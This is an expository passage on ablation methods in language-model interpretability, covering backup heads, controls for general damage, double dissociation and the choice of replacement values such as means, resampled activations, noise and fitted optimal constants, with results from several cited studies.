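Replacing the activation with 4, the average over both statements, would give a dose of 0 for both. But a mean over many pairs won't match every pair's midpoint. The mismatch matters most when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In the data that Ahmad and colleagues used, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement supplies the value.

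### Finding the backups

A researcher can find a backup by ablating a second component after removing the first. In the three-module example, zeroing M3 has no effect while M2 is present, but lowers accuracy by 50 points once M2 has been removed.

Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a set of components S that is already known to matter. For every other component u, the score is

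score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

They measure each effect by how much the model's logits change, giving more weight to likely tokens, so the method doesn't require the right answer. If a component matters equally in both conditions, its score is zero. A backup gets a high score because it matters more once S is gone. Ablating components one at a time in the intact model can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

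The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. A known backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the known backups ranked no better than chance, so the method was not just picking out heads that matter in any damaged model.

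When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its values from the intact run, the known backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of that increase did not come from rescaling by the normalisation.

The method can find backups only for components the researcher already suspects. Some of the highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small were not among the eight known backups. On a wider range of head types, the scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A high score is a reason to test a head further, for example by holding it at its normal output after the first ablation and checking whether performance falls.

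## How is general damage mistaken for a task-specific effect?

To answer an arithmetic question, a language model has to recognise the words and symbols, work out which calculation to do, and write the answer in the expected form. An ablation that damages any of these abilities will lower the arithmetic score, so a lower score after zeroing a head is not enough to conclude that the head does arithmetic.

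*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 81.3 percentage points. The same ablation lowered programming scores by 63.4 points and scores on four general question sets by 37.9. On one set of programming exercises, the model kept writing the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the question was. A researcher who tested only mathematics could easily have concluded that the head was specific to mathematics.

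Some effects of zero-ablation are task-specific. Zeroing the five heads that matter most for GSM8K lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 40 points but lowered the general score by only 1.0. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

Whether a head looks task-specific also depends on the comparison tasks. Zeroing the harmful second-layer head raised the average score on swearing and rhyming by 0.3 points. If those had been the only comparison tasks, the head would have looked highly specific to mathematics and programming.

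### Dividing up a 30-point drop

A circuit is a set of components that researchers believe produces a behaviour. Suppose a researcher has identified an arithmetic circuit of 20 attention heads in a model that answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly.

| What the researcher zeroes | Arithmetic accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | None |
| The arithmetic circuit | 50% | 30 points |
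| 20 random heads from the same layers | 58% | 22 points |
| The circuit for a grammar task | 52% | 28 points |

The random heads are a matched control. Removing 20 random heads from these layers lowers performance by about 22 points, so only about 8 of the 30 points depend on which heads the researcher chose.

Most of those 8 points are not specific to arithmetic either. Zeroing the grammar circuit lowers arithmetic accuracy by 28 points, so removing heads that matter for grammar also hurts arithmetic more than removing random heads does. That leaves only 2 points specific to arithmetic, a difference of four answers on 200 test questions, which could easily be chance.

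### Five heads in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, by Juli Huang, makes comparisons like these for single heads in GPT-2 small. In the target task, the model was given four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. The control task was to add two numbers between 1 and 20.

Huang had found the coding mistake described earlier, zeroing after the output projection, in existing research code. The mistake was just as misleading in DistilGPT2, a relative of GPT-2 small with half as many layers, where the measured effects had a correlation of only 0.001 with the correct ones.

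#### When accuracy has no room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%. This is especially misleading in a control task, because any drop on the target task will then look specific to that task.

When a model is almost always right, an ablation can greatly reduce its confidence without changing its accuracy. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.4, and no other word is above 0.3. The model still gives the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-probability of the correct word falls by 0.81. Huang therefore used log-probability to choose the heads and to measure their effects.

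*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared removing selected groups of layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing the same number of random layers. Here too, average accuracy on five benchmarks was similar in both cases, but removing random layers increased perplexity more.

#### Better than random, but not clearly specific

Huang ranked all 144 heads on half of the copying examples and measured the top five on the other half. Separate examples are necessary because the highest scores in a ranking are partly luck. Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top five would still average about 0.2 on the examples used to choose them, but about zero on new examples. Huang's ranking was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves.

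For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Specificity is the effect on copying minus the effect on addition. All effects are in nats, the unit of natural-log probability.

| Average effect per head | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
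| Random heads from the same layers, on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity of the selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity of random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, an effect of 0.412 nats on copying means that zeroing a selected head typically lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of the random sets did as much damage to copying. But zeroing the selected heads also had an effect of 0.273 nats on addition, about two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects, or specificity, was 0.139 nats, and roughly 8% of the random sets had a specificity at least that high (p = 0.078).

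Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task instead of 200. Zeroing the selected heads again damaged copying far more than zeroing either kind of random set. But specificity fell to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274. More data normally makes a real effect easier to detect, so this result counts against the heads being specific to copying.

The test can detect specificity when it exists. In DistilGPT2, ablating the selected heads increased the loss on addition by only about 0.09 nats, and no random set of heads matched their specificity (p = 0.001).

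GPT-2 small can't add, so the control measures changes in the probability of an answer the model would not have given. A task the model can do would be a more informative control. Huang also zeroed the heads one at a time and averaged the results, which can miss heads that compensate for each other. Huang didn't repeat the experiment with mean ablation, so some of the damage may be spoofing.

Random heads can differ from the selected ones in ways other than layer, such as magnitude. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for components that represent harm, matched its random heads for both layer and magnitude. In 6 of 28 comparisons, the random heads had a larger effect than the selected ones. The selected neurons had a larger effect than their matched controls in every comparison.

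### Circuits that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested specificity more broadly, on six tasks, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science questions.

The researchers scored components with two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate how the log-probability of the correct answer would change if a component took its activation from an altered prompt. The researchers scored components on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

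Their measure of necessity includes a matched control, which is a random set with the same number of components of each type, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy with the control zeroed − accuracy with the circuit zeroed) / accuracy of the intact model

In the invented example, this is (58 − 50)/80 = 0.10. The formula from Barez and colleagues, which has no control, gives 1 − 50/80 = 0.375.

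To measure specificity, they compared the damage from different circuits on the same task:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A after zeroing A's circuit − average drop on A after zeroing each other task's circuit

With grammar as the only other task, the gap in the example is 30 − 28 = 2 points. These are the averages that Li and Subramani found over all tasks and models:

| Circuit consists of | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap with zeros | Specificity gap with means |
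|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The first row shows why a random control is not enough. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks chosen by EAP-IG had the highest necessity, yet zeroing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as zeroing its own. A method that picks components that matter for every task will beat a random selection on every task.

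Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation, replacing activations with their averages over altered prompts for the task under test. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The specificity gaps also stayed small, so zero being an unusual input can't explain them. A better replacement value can reduce spoofing, but removing these components still harms many tasks because they supply information those tasks need.

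#### Why the circuits overlap

The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads was an attention sink, which gave 7.9 times as much attention to the first token as to the body of the prompt.

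The overlap was extreme in the Gemma 2 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for addition contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Ablating that many blocks should make the model fail at almost any task. Only two MLP blocks are left outside the circuit for the random control, so the control can't match the circuit by type. The necessity figures for this model may therefore be too high. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the random control.

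The specificity gap can have a floor effect. If ablating either of two circuits makes the model fail a task completely, the gap is zero even if one ablation did much more damage inside the model. Large circuits make this more likely. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. From 5% upwards, nearly all the circuits of heads and MLP blocks lost their specificity.

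Addition was also an exception when the researchers separated the shared components from those exclusive to one task. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of addition accuracy and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, zeroing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The neuron circuits were specific, but they described each task poorly. On a typical example, the task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons that scored highest for that example. The equivalent figure for circuits of heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG was 89%. Zeroing the neuron circuit for the indirect object task also left accuracy unchanged.

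### Shared components may still do the work

Li and Subramani also consider a reply to their criticism, which is that models may learn general-purpose operations and use them for many tasks, just as a programmer calls the same function from different programs. Such reuse could help a model handle new problems. If an MLP block retrieves the meanings of words, answering both grammar and arithmetic questions depends on it, and a circuit that left it out would be incomplete.

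This reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim. The model may still use the component for arithmetic, but the overlap shows that the component isn't specific to arithmetic, so an engineer couldn't remove it to take away arithmetic alone.

Shared components can also mean that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani cite earlier research in which the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. To support this explanation, researchers need to show that the shared components matter less for tasks that don't need the algorithm. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions, which suggests a more general function.

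Li and Subramani's results don't rule out task-specific attention heads. The ablation in Llama-3.1-8B left other abilities mostly intact, but it removed only five of the model's 1,024 heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers had also set aside the few heads whose removal harmed many tasks. Li and Subramani usually removed dozens of components at a time, many of them MLP blocks. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require long answers.

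### Loss on unrelated text

Perplexity on ordinary text helps separate general damage from the intended effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's own earlier answers influence its later ones. Removing one direction from the activations of 19 models eliminated at least 86% of this influence, with an increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text that varied between models.

When the researchers left the first token unchanged, removing the direction still eliminated the influence, but perplexity now rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. Most of the general damage had come from changing the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink and can hold the massive activations that some models need.

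A small change in perplexity on Wikipedia articles does not prove that an effect is specific. The articles contain little arithmetic or code, so a model could lose the ability to handle either and still predict the text well. The researchers therefore also tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where changes in accuracy ranged from −3.5 to +1.3 points.

### Double dissociation

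Even a comparison with other tasks can mislead, because some tasks are more fragile. Suppose general damage lowers a model's chance of getting each token right from 100% to 90%. Accuracy on one-token answers falls to 90%. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, accuracy falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same damage lowers accuracy by 10 points on one task and about 65 on the other, although it is specific to neither.

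Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region harms one ability more and damage to another region harms a second ability more. The equivalent for a model needs two ablations and two tasks:

| | Drop in grammar | Drop in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the grammar neurons | 30 points | 5 points |
| Zero the arithmetic neurons | 5 points | 30 points |

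If the two ablations differed only in how much general damage they did, the more severe one would reduce performance more on both tasks. In these invented results, each ablation is the more harmful of the two on one task, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, then disrupted those neurons while the model did a different task.

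| Neurons chosen for a task in | Drop on other tasks in the same area | Drop on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Han and colleagues avoided zeros in the main experiment because they can cause drops in performance unrelated to a neuron's function. They instead gave each neuron the value it would take on an altered version of the same question, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. But this replacement may not reveal general damage. If a grammar neuron has the same value on both additions, the replacement changes nothing, even if the model needs that value to do addition. The similar results they got with mean ablation and zero-ablation therefore matter, because those methods do remove such values.

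These results agree with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons can be task-specific, and extend it to much larger models. They also show that whole areas of ability can be partly separate, whereas Li and Subramani compared individual tasks.

An apparent difference in damage between two abilities can depend on how their scores are scaled. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested whether ablations in a language model damage comprehension and production differently. It used graded scores instead of right-or-wrong accuracy, and controlled for severity by measuring how far each ablation moved the next-token probabilities. The researchers still had to withdraw their index of which ability suffered more at each component, because its value depended on the scales of the two scores.

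Comparing two ablations on the same task avoids this difficulty. Whether losing 3 units of comprehension is worse than losing 2 units of production depends on the units. But if one ablation reduces comprehension more than another, changing the units doesn't reverse the order. The specificity gap also compares circuits on one task at a time.

### Ablating something that should not matter

A negative control is an intervention that should have no effect if the researcher's explanation is right. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil looked in the residual streams of eight models for a direction that distinguishes cases where the model gives in from cases where it keeps its answer.

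The researchers used AUROC to measure how well a direction separates capitulations from cases in which the model held firm. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so chance is 0.5. They decided beforehand to reject any direction with an AUROC below 0.70, but still ablated one rejected direction as a control. If removing it had also reduced capitulation, the cause could have been a general disturbance to the model.

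| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation after ablation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Aamir and Bin Adil used held-out questions for all three tests. The rejected direction had no detectable effect, so they conclude that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B comes from a specific mechanism.

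The control is weaker than this suggests. Its confidence interval includes −4.8 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. It also comes from a different model, which may respond differently to any disturbance. Ablating a rejected or random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would be a better test. The Llama result does rule out a reduction of 4.8 points, so the ablation procedure doesn't reduce capitulation by that much in every model.

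### Reading what the model writes

A wrong final answer can have many causes, and reading the generated text helps to distinguish them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* gives examples from models whose reasoning heads the researchers had zeroed. Sometimes the model kept writing text that resembled reasoning but never reached the phrase "The answer is". In other cases it mixed names and quantities from the prompt's worked examples into the new problem, or repeated the same arithmetic steps. All of these count as errors in an accuracy score, but only the last is plainly a failure of calculation. When the researchers zeroed the same number of random heads instead, the text more often kept its overall structure, even when the answer was wrong.

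Han and colleagues also read the text their models produced. Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This supports the double dissociation without relying on a score.

Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of conversations both with and without the ablation. The loops came from the software that lets researchers change activations, since the same weights produced loops in under 1% of conversations in ordinary software. Someone who read only the ablated model's answers could have blamed the ablation for the loops.

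## What can be put in place of zero, and what does each choice assume?

Random controls and unrelated tasks help show whether an ablation's damage is specific, but they don't change the value that later components receive. Researchers can also change that value, and most use an average, a value from another input, noise, or a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | Main weakness |
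|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over varied text | Everything specific to the input | The component's usual average | The component may never produce this value |
| Mean over one task's prompts | Whatever differs between the prompts | Whatever the prompts share | Hides information that all the prompts share |
| Value from a random input | Everything specific to this input | A realistic value | Supplies the content of the wrong input |
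| Value from a paired prompt | The detail that differs between the two prompts | Everything else the two prompts share | Needs a suitable partner for every prompt |
| Original value plus noise | Some information, depending on the noise | The rest of the original | The result depends on the amount of noise |
| Optimal constant | Everything specific to the input | A fitted constant | Needs fitting for each task |

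### The mean

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation. A researcher who uses the mean still has to choose which inputs to average over and whether to average each token position separately.

Replacing a component's output with its average over ordinary text keeps only the part that doesn't depend on the text's subject. *Circuit Breaking* used such a mean in a second version of its experiment on toxic text. The search removed 84 connections with means, compared with 12 with zeros, for a similar effect on toxicity. A likely reason is that the mean usually changes a later component's input less than zero does, though the researchers also changed one setting of the search.

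Averaging each position separately keeps more information than taking one average over all positions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does this for arithmetic prompts, using averages from number pairs that aren't in the test. If every prompt had the form "23 + 45 =", the replacement at the plus sign would be an average over other plus signs, so it would still indicate that the token is a plus sign.

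A position-wise mean, or a value from the same position in another prompt, still contains the token's position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example from a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses only positional information from one of its connections, and that information is the same at a given position in every prompt. Both replacements therefore preserve everything the model uses from that connection. Zero removes it, and an average over all positions would too.

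Averaging activations separately at each position requires enough prompts at every position. The indirect object prompts that Li and Janson used differ in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation, and ablation would remove nothing. To avoid this, they took a single mean across all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

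The result of mean-ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Every indirect object prompt repeats a name, so a mean over these prompts keeps any signal that a name has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names, so their means don't contain that signal.

Even the number of prompts can affect the result. A mean over n random prompts misses the true mean by a random amount. In the linear case, this raises the expected squared error from Var to

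Var + Var/n

With a mean taken over one prompt, the error is 2 Var, the same as for resampling. It falls to about 1.14 Var with seven prompts and 1.01 Var with a hundred. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a result consistent with this. When the researchers kept the indirect object circuit published by Wang and colleagues and replaced everything else with means, the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

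### A value from another input

*Causal scrubbing* prefers resample ablation to zero or mean ablation for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter. Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input, while zero and mean ablation replace it with a constant. The paper makes three objections to using a constant.

Replacing an activation with zero or with its mean can take the model off-distribution. Suppose a component outputs −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Its mean is 0, a value it never produces, so training did not determine how later layers should respond to it.

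Setting a module to its mean can affect the score unpredictably. Redwood's researchers imagine a model that predicts numbers and happens to give larger answers when one module is at its mean, although that module is irrelevant to the test inputs. Suppose the mean adds 3 to every answer, and the right answer is 10. If the model would have predicted 12, its error grows from 2 to 5 and the module looks useful. If it would have predicted 8, its error shrinks from 2 to 1 and the module looks harmful.

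A module whose output is held constant can act only as a fixed bias, but the model may depend on how that output normally varies. In the dropout example, resampling M2 shows that the model uses it, while zeroing M2 does not reveal this.

One objection to resampling is that the replacement value carries content from the input it came from, a problem called spoofing. If a prompt asks for the capital of France and the replacement comes from a prompt about Italy, a head that retrieves capitals will supply "Rome".

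The problem is worse when the prompts differ in structure. Li and Janson compared the indirect object task with one in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18". The prompts about years all have the same structure, so a resampled activation comes from the corresponding word in another prompt. The indirect object prompts follow several patterns, so an activation from a name might replace one from a verb. Resampling caused relatively little loss on the years task but a lot on the indirect object task.

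Resampled content can also create an apparent effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to have a small advantage on the band of inputs they were extracted from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under position-wise mean ablation. The researchers attribute it to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

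How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the experiment. If a component is irrelevant, replacing its activations with those from any other input should not hurt the model's performance, so this replacement is a fair and demanding test of that claim. But if performance does drop, the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the component's information contributed, because part of the drop comes from inserting wrong information.

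Resampling can be too demanding a test to be practical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges the three objections but still uses mean ablation. Its researchers found in early experiments that resampling was much harder for a circuit to pass, and they argue that mean ablation loses little faithfulness by comparison.

Anyone who resamples several components also has to choose between taking all the replacements from one input, which keeps them consistent with one another, and taking each from a different input. Separate inputs break the correlations between components, so the ablation tests a more specific claim. *Causal scrubbing* describes both as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses.

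### A value from a paired prompt

Counterfactual ablation also takes the replacement from another prompt, but the researcher designs that prompt to differ from the original in a chosen way. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the kind of question. Activations from an Italian version of the original prompt change the language but keep the landmark. If replacing a component's output affects the model's prediction only when the replacement comes from the Italian prompt, the component probably deals with language rather than landmarks.

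The method can find only components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and then asking the same about Joe Biden. Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal components that identify the politician, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country, which do the same thing in both runs.

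A researcher can also reverse the swap, by inserting an activation from the original run into the run on the altered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two directions can give different results:

- If the answer requires both A and B, replacing either one in the original run destroys the answer. Restoring only one in the altered run doesn't bring it back.
- If either A or B is enough, replacing one in the original run has no effect. Restoring one in the altered run brings the answer back.

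Counterfactual ablation of one component at a time can miss backup heads, as zero-ablation can, because they resemble the case where either of two components is enough on its own.

The greatest practical difficulty is finding suitable pairs of prompts. Li and Janson point out that adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word along by one position, so the activation for "city" would be replaced by the activation for "a". The same problem arises if the altered prompt changes the order of two sentences or contains misspelt words, which the model splits into different tokens. Each task also needs new pairs, which are hard to design for broad abilities such as writing grammatically.

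Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with one from a similar prompt, so the replacement can retain useful information about the original prompt. It is therefore a partial ablation, and may understate how much information the component supplies.

### Noise

Adding random noise ε to an activation has a surprising consequence in the linear case. If the reader passes the output on unchanged, the squared error is

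‖(a(x) + ε) − a(x)‖² = ‖ε‖²

Adding random noise ε to a component's output causes an error that doesn't depend on the output itself. If the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, the average squared error is 4 both for a component that always outputs 10 and for one that outputs 9 or 11. If a downstream component multiplies the output by weights W, the squared error in the result is ‖Wε‖². This measures how sensitive the downstream component is to changes in the output, but not how much information the output contains.

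Researchers have more often added noise to the input. In studies of where models store facts, they added it to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers recovered the original answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this method with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "Colosseum". The noise in that comparison had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

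Adding noise to the subject made factual recall in GPT-2 XL appear to depend heavily on the MLP blocks around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher across the experiments than when the subject was replaced with another. The two methods also identified different heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution. One head in the first layer normally attends from the second occurrence of a name to the first, which helps the model notice the repetition. Under noise, this attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head appeared to harm performance. They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original studies used.

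Another version replaces the activation entirely with noise, drawing each number from a normal distribution with that number's usual mean and standard deviation. This removes all information about the input and, in the linear case, adds an error of 2 Var, the same as resampling. But drawing the numbers separately destroys the correlations between them, so the resulting vector may be one the component would never produce.

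Gong and colleagues compared four replacements in their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they ablated heads one at a time, the AUROC for recognising a known backup was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means. With their own method, which removes the name movers first, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for all four, so in this case that step mattered much more than the choice of replacement.

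### The optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform without any of the information in a component. Their answer is to replace the component's output with the constant a* that does the least harm. For any constant v, let

g(v) = average over inputs x of L(M(x with do(a := v)), M(x))

Then a* is the value of v that minimizes g(v). L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the intact model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the ablated model's.

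Suppose the intact model gives "John" a probability of 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1. If the ablated model gives each name 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives "John" 0.1 and "Mary" 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. Confidence in the wrong name therefore increases the divergence much more than uncertainty does.

#### Why no other replacement can do less harm

Let V be any replacement that does not depend on the input. It may be a constant, such as zero, or random, such as a resampled activation. The proof has three steps:

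1. Consider only the cases in which V takes some particular value v. Because V is independent of the input, these cases contain the same mix of inputs as any others, so the average loss in them is g(v).
2. By the definition of a*, g(v) can't be smaller than g(a*).
3. The expected loss over all cases is an average of such values, so it can't be smaller than g(a*) either.

This covers zero, the mean, resampled values and replacement by pure noise, but not counterfactual ablation or added noise, because those replacements depend on the input.

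The optimal constant can differ from the mean. In the earlier example of a reader that computes (a − 10)², the mean causes an error, but 9 and 11 cause none, so both are optimal.

#### Fitting the constant

No formula gives a* for a real transformer, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. They start with the constant at the component's mean, measure the loss on a small batch of prompts, and move the constant slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. They repeat this with new batches.

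For an attention head, they fitted a constant to replace the head's result before the output projection. This keeps the replacement within the part of the residual stream that the head can write to. In their tests of single components, they fitted a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and a single constant for all later positions.

#### Results on the indirect object task

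Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. For each ablation method, the table shows the average effect over all components, measured by KL divergence. It also shows, for the median component, the optimal constant's effect as a percentage of that method's effect. The last column shows how closely the method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

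| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

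Zero, the mean, a resampled value and the optimal constant all delete the same information, so any harm beyond what the optimal constant does is spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounted for at least 89% of the effect of zeroing, 82% of the effect of resampling and 67% of the effect of using the mean. The mean did about three times as much harm as the optimal constant, but the two would be the same if the linear calculation held, so the nonlinear parts of the model matter a great deal here.

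Zeroing might do even worse in experiments that apply it at every position, including the first token. Li and Janson never replaced the first token's activations, because these are the same for every prompt and attention heads may rely on them.

The high rank correlation supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson argue that counterfactual ablation may be the best of the earlier methods when suitable pairs exist, because the shared words prevent many conflicts between the replacement and the rest of the model. Despite the correlation, the sizes of the effects can differ. The two methods gave similar effects for the median component, but the average effect was more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation. A few components with very large counterfactual effects probably explain most of this gap.

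Li and Janson also used fitted constants in place of noise to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and found that the constants separated the layers that mattered from the rest much more clearly. After replacing the subject's embeddings, they restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. With fitted constants, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise.

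### Limits of the optimal constant

The best constant can depend on the task, and it also depends on which other components the researcher ablates. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, fitted new constants for every circuit they tested, which took about 10,000 training updates for each indirect object circuit. Larger models require more computation, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, report that optimal ablation takes too long to run on them.

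Some spoofing can remain after fitting. Suppose a later layer predicts "John" with near certainty when a component's output is positive, and "Mary" when it is negative. Without the component's information, the model should ideally give each name a probability of 0.5, but almost any constant makes it confident in one of them. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component that normally conveys strong and exact information may have no neutral value.

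The fitted constant can also activate a mechanism the intact model doesn't use. In the dropout example, the optimal constant for M2 is zero, which switches on the backup, so M2 would again look irrelevant. Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has several backup heads for the indirect object task.

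A low average loss can hide failures on rare inputs, because these have little influence on the average that optimal constants are fitted to minimise. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 0.9% of the indirect object prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. They kept the 26 heads of the published circuit, along with the MLP blocks, and replaced the outputs of all other heads. With optimal constants, the circuit agreed with the model on almost every prompt that the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 10.0% of its errors, compared with 15.2% with means. Resampling raised this to 40.6%, but reduced agreement on the correctly answered prompts to about 91%.

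A constant that does less harm isn't necessarily better for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues used one circuit-finding method with three kinds of replacement, then scored how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model, with 0 being a perfect match. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75.

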